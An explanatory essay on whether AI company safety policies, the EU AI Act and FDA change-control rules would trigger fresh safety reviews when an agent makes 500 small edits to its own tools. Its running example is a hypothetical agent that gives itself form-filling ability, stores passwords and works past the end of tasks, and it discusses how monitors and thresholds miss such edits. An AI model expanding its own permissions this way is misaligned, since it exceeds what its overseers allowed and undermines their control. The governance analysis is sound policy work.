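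OpenAI's original rule set a shorter interval. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, it required evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled. If compute grew by a factor of 64, this rule would require six rounds of tests, compared with three under Anthropic's. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended the shorter interval by citing in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This ability had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so another important ability might plausibly emerge over a threefold increase and go untested under a fourfold rule. Neither interval helps with the agent in the example, because its edits use no training compute.

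### Reports on a schedule

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced these triggers with Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all models in public use and any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research are always covered. A new release doesn't need its own report, but Anthropic must publish a separate discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than any in the latest report, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model must be covered.

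Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. A report may now describe the company's models and actions as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also now compares each new public model with all the models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, in a Risk Report or a system card (the technical document that accompanies a release). The reference point can therefore move with every release, but only if Anthropic publishes an analysis. This limits drift, though a brief analysis of a small change could take the place of a thorough one.

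Neither of these off-cycle triggers has a numerical threshold. Anthropic has to determine that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous, so someone must do an initial assessment of a change to decide whether it needs a further one. The 2024 policy addressed this by using simple automated tests to decide when to run more demanding ones.

A Risk Report is also not a gate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can use a report to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

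The 500 edits might come up in a report indirectly. Anthropic promises either to follow the safeguards a report describes or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. If the January report had described limits on what the agent could do on outside services, the three edits would be a departure. Readers would generally learn of it in the next report, after the agent had been working that way for months.

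The same Anthropic policy tries to define the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement by the pace of progress instead of the number of changes. One way to cross the threshold is for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest pace seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The measure is so broad that an agent could rewrite its tools thousands of times without visibly affecting it.

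### Permission to continue a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument about deploying a system in a given context, as other safety-critical industries have. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

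On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed making the training run the unit. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody can yet analyse as rigorously as that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

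*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The case covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A different team member writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI would follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

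The pause plan makes the unit flexible. Permission covers a whole run, but it lapses if one of the assumptions behind it fails, however little training has happened. These assumptions are the A in the general form of a safety claim. There was already a precedent for holding a run back. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

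The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not apply to internal or external deployment. A developer could therefore change an agent's prompts, tools and memory without writing a new safety case. But if a later training run used the new tools, its safety case would have to cover them.

In November, OpenAI added reviews at other points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes, practical use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The agent in the example stays in one stage from January to June, so its edits would not trigger a review.

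They might still set off an alarm. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. According to Help Net Security, classifiers inspect the model's activity at each token, the small unit of text that a model produces, and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look at the full sequence of events. Such a system could catch the agent logging in somewhere without authorization, but it would be less likely to flag the edit that lets the browsing tool fill in forms.

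OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, also covers internal use less than external deployment. Its processes apply to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and for general-purpose models. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market or into service. It needs another after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a different company makes such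 a change, it takes over the provider's duties.

The size of the change doesn't matter under this definition. If the agent in the example screened job applicants, a one-line edit that turned off its logging could be a substantial modification, because high-risk systems must be able to keep logs. The developer could make hundreds of larger edits without a new assessment if the edits didn't affect the system's compliance or purpose.

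It is less clear how the definition, which refers to "a change", applies to many edits that each lower the system's accuracy a little. The answer depends on whether one compares each version with the previous version or with the one that passed the assessment.

If a system keeps learning in use, the Act does not count changes to it as substantial modifications when the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act also excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, so an internal research agent may fall outside these rules.

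In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified one. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the original figure use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ if the original has "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

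A company can fine-tune a model without becoming its provider if it uses less than a third of the original training compute. Four fine-tunings that each use 10% add up to 40%, so whether the company crosses the threshold again depends on whether they count as one modification or four. Edits to prompts, tools and memory never reach the threshold, however many there are, because they involve no training.

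The guidelines treat the original provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, so further training does not create a new model with new duties. But if the model has systemic risk, the provider has to keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is in use. A company that signs the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, agrees to update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that the argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained access to more tools. Of all the company and EU rules, this comes closest to describing the 500 edits, but it depends on the company realising that the edits have undermined its argument.

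### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Since 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the plan is approved, the company can make the changes in it without applying again.

The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol includes what data the maker will use and what results a new version must achieve. For software that looks for fractures in X-rays, for example, a plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided the software still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of test images.

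The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific modifications that the maker can verify. To guard against drift, the maker should also compare the device with each modification to the device without any, and describe the collective effect of making all of them. The FDA's general guidance has a similar safeguard for changes made outside a plan. The maker compares the changed device with the version that the agency most recently cleared, rather than the version just before the change, and considers all the changes since clearance together.

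A plan lets the regulator examine many small steps in advance as one step. This works well for retraining on new images because the maker can describe in January what it will do in May. An agent that invents its own improvements can't list 500 edits beforehand, but its developer could describe a class of edits, such as bug fixes that give no tool any new ability. The edit that lets the browsing tool fill in forms would fall outside that plan, so someone would have to decide whether to allow it before the agent could use it.

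### Which rules would catch the 500 edits?

| Rule | What can change without a new assessment | Would the 500 edits lead to one before June? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | Up to six months of fine-tuning and of work on prompts and tools | No, the six months end in July |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anything the company doesn't judge significantly riskier, until the next report | Possibly, if a scheduled report covers the agent |
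| OpenAI, cases for training | Prompts, tools, memory and internal use | No, unless a training run uses the new tools |
| OpenAI, reviews between stages | Changes within one stage | No, though monitors may flag the agent's behaviour |
| EU, high-risk systems | Planned changes, and others that leave compliance and purpose alone | Only if the agent has a high-risk use and an edit affects compliance |
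| EU, modified general-purpose models | Fine-tuning with up to a third of the original compute, and all tool edits | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Changes that leave the argument for safety intact | Yes, if the company sees that the new tools undermine it |
| FDA change plan | Changes that the plan describes | Yes, at the first significant edit outside the plan, if the agent were a medical device |

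Even when a rule leads to an assessment, testers may miss the edits. They often run a model with their own tools because they want to know what the model can do. A full evaluation of the January model in April could therefore be accurate and still miss that the agent now stores passwords. Testers would have to run the agent with the tools it has given itself to find the problem.

Unusually, the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agentic systems as well as models, including important ones that only OpenAI's employees use. It covers a system only if the system represents a substantial increase in capability. When a system changes through 500 small edits, it is hard to say which edit meets that condition.

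### The case for coarse triggers

The main argument for waiting is that testing takes time. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic hoped to finish each round of comprehensive testing and the resulting decision within about a month. At that rate, assessing 500 edits one after another would take nearly 42 years. Frequent testing can also make each test worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval.

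Companies also need to know in advance which rules apply to them. A firm that wants to fine-tune someone else's model can usually estimate beforehand whether the computing power it will use will cross the one-third threshold. It is harder to predict whether a change will "affect compliance". If every edit might create new legal duties, a firm might delay even security fixes.

A quantity that is easy to count may have little to do with danger. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much training has changed a model, but it is useless for judging how much an agent has changed by learning to store passwords. A time limit will at least be reached eventually. But AI systems now make changes faster than people do, so a six-month interval that once held a few dozen changes to an agent's tools may now hold thousands, making the step larger.

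Developers can run a cheap check on everything and save the full assessment for changes that fail it, since people would struggle to review every edit. OpenAI's token-by-token monitoring is one such check, and Help Net Security reports that it adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That is a considerable expense, but far less than the cost of a safety case for each change.

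The developer in the example could use a simpler check by requiring a review of any edit that gives a tool a new permission. Automatically comparing permissions before and after each edit would flag the form-filling and stored-password edits, leaving two edits to review instead of 500. This check would miss the third edit unless someone had listed working after the end of a task as a permission.
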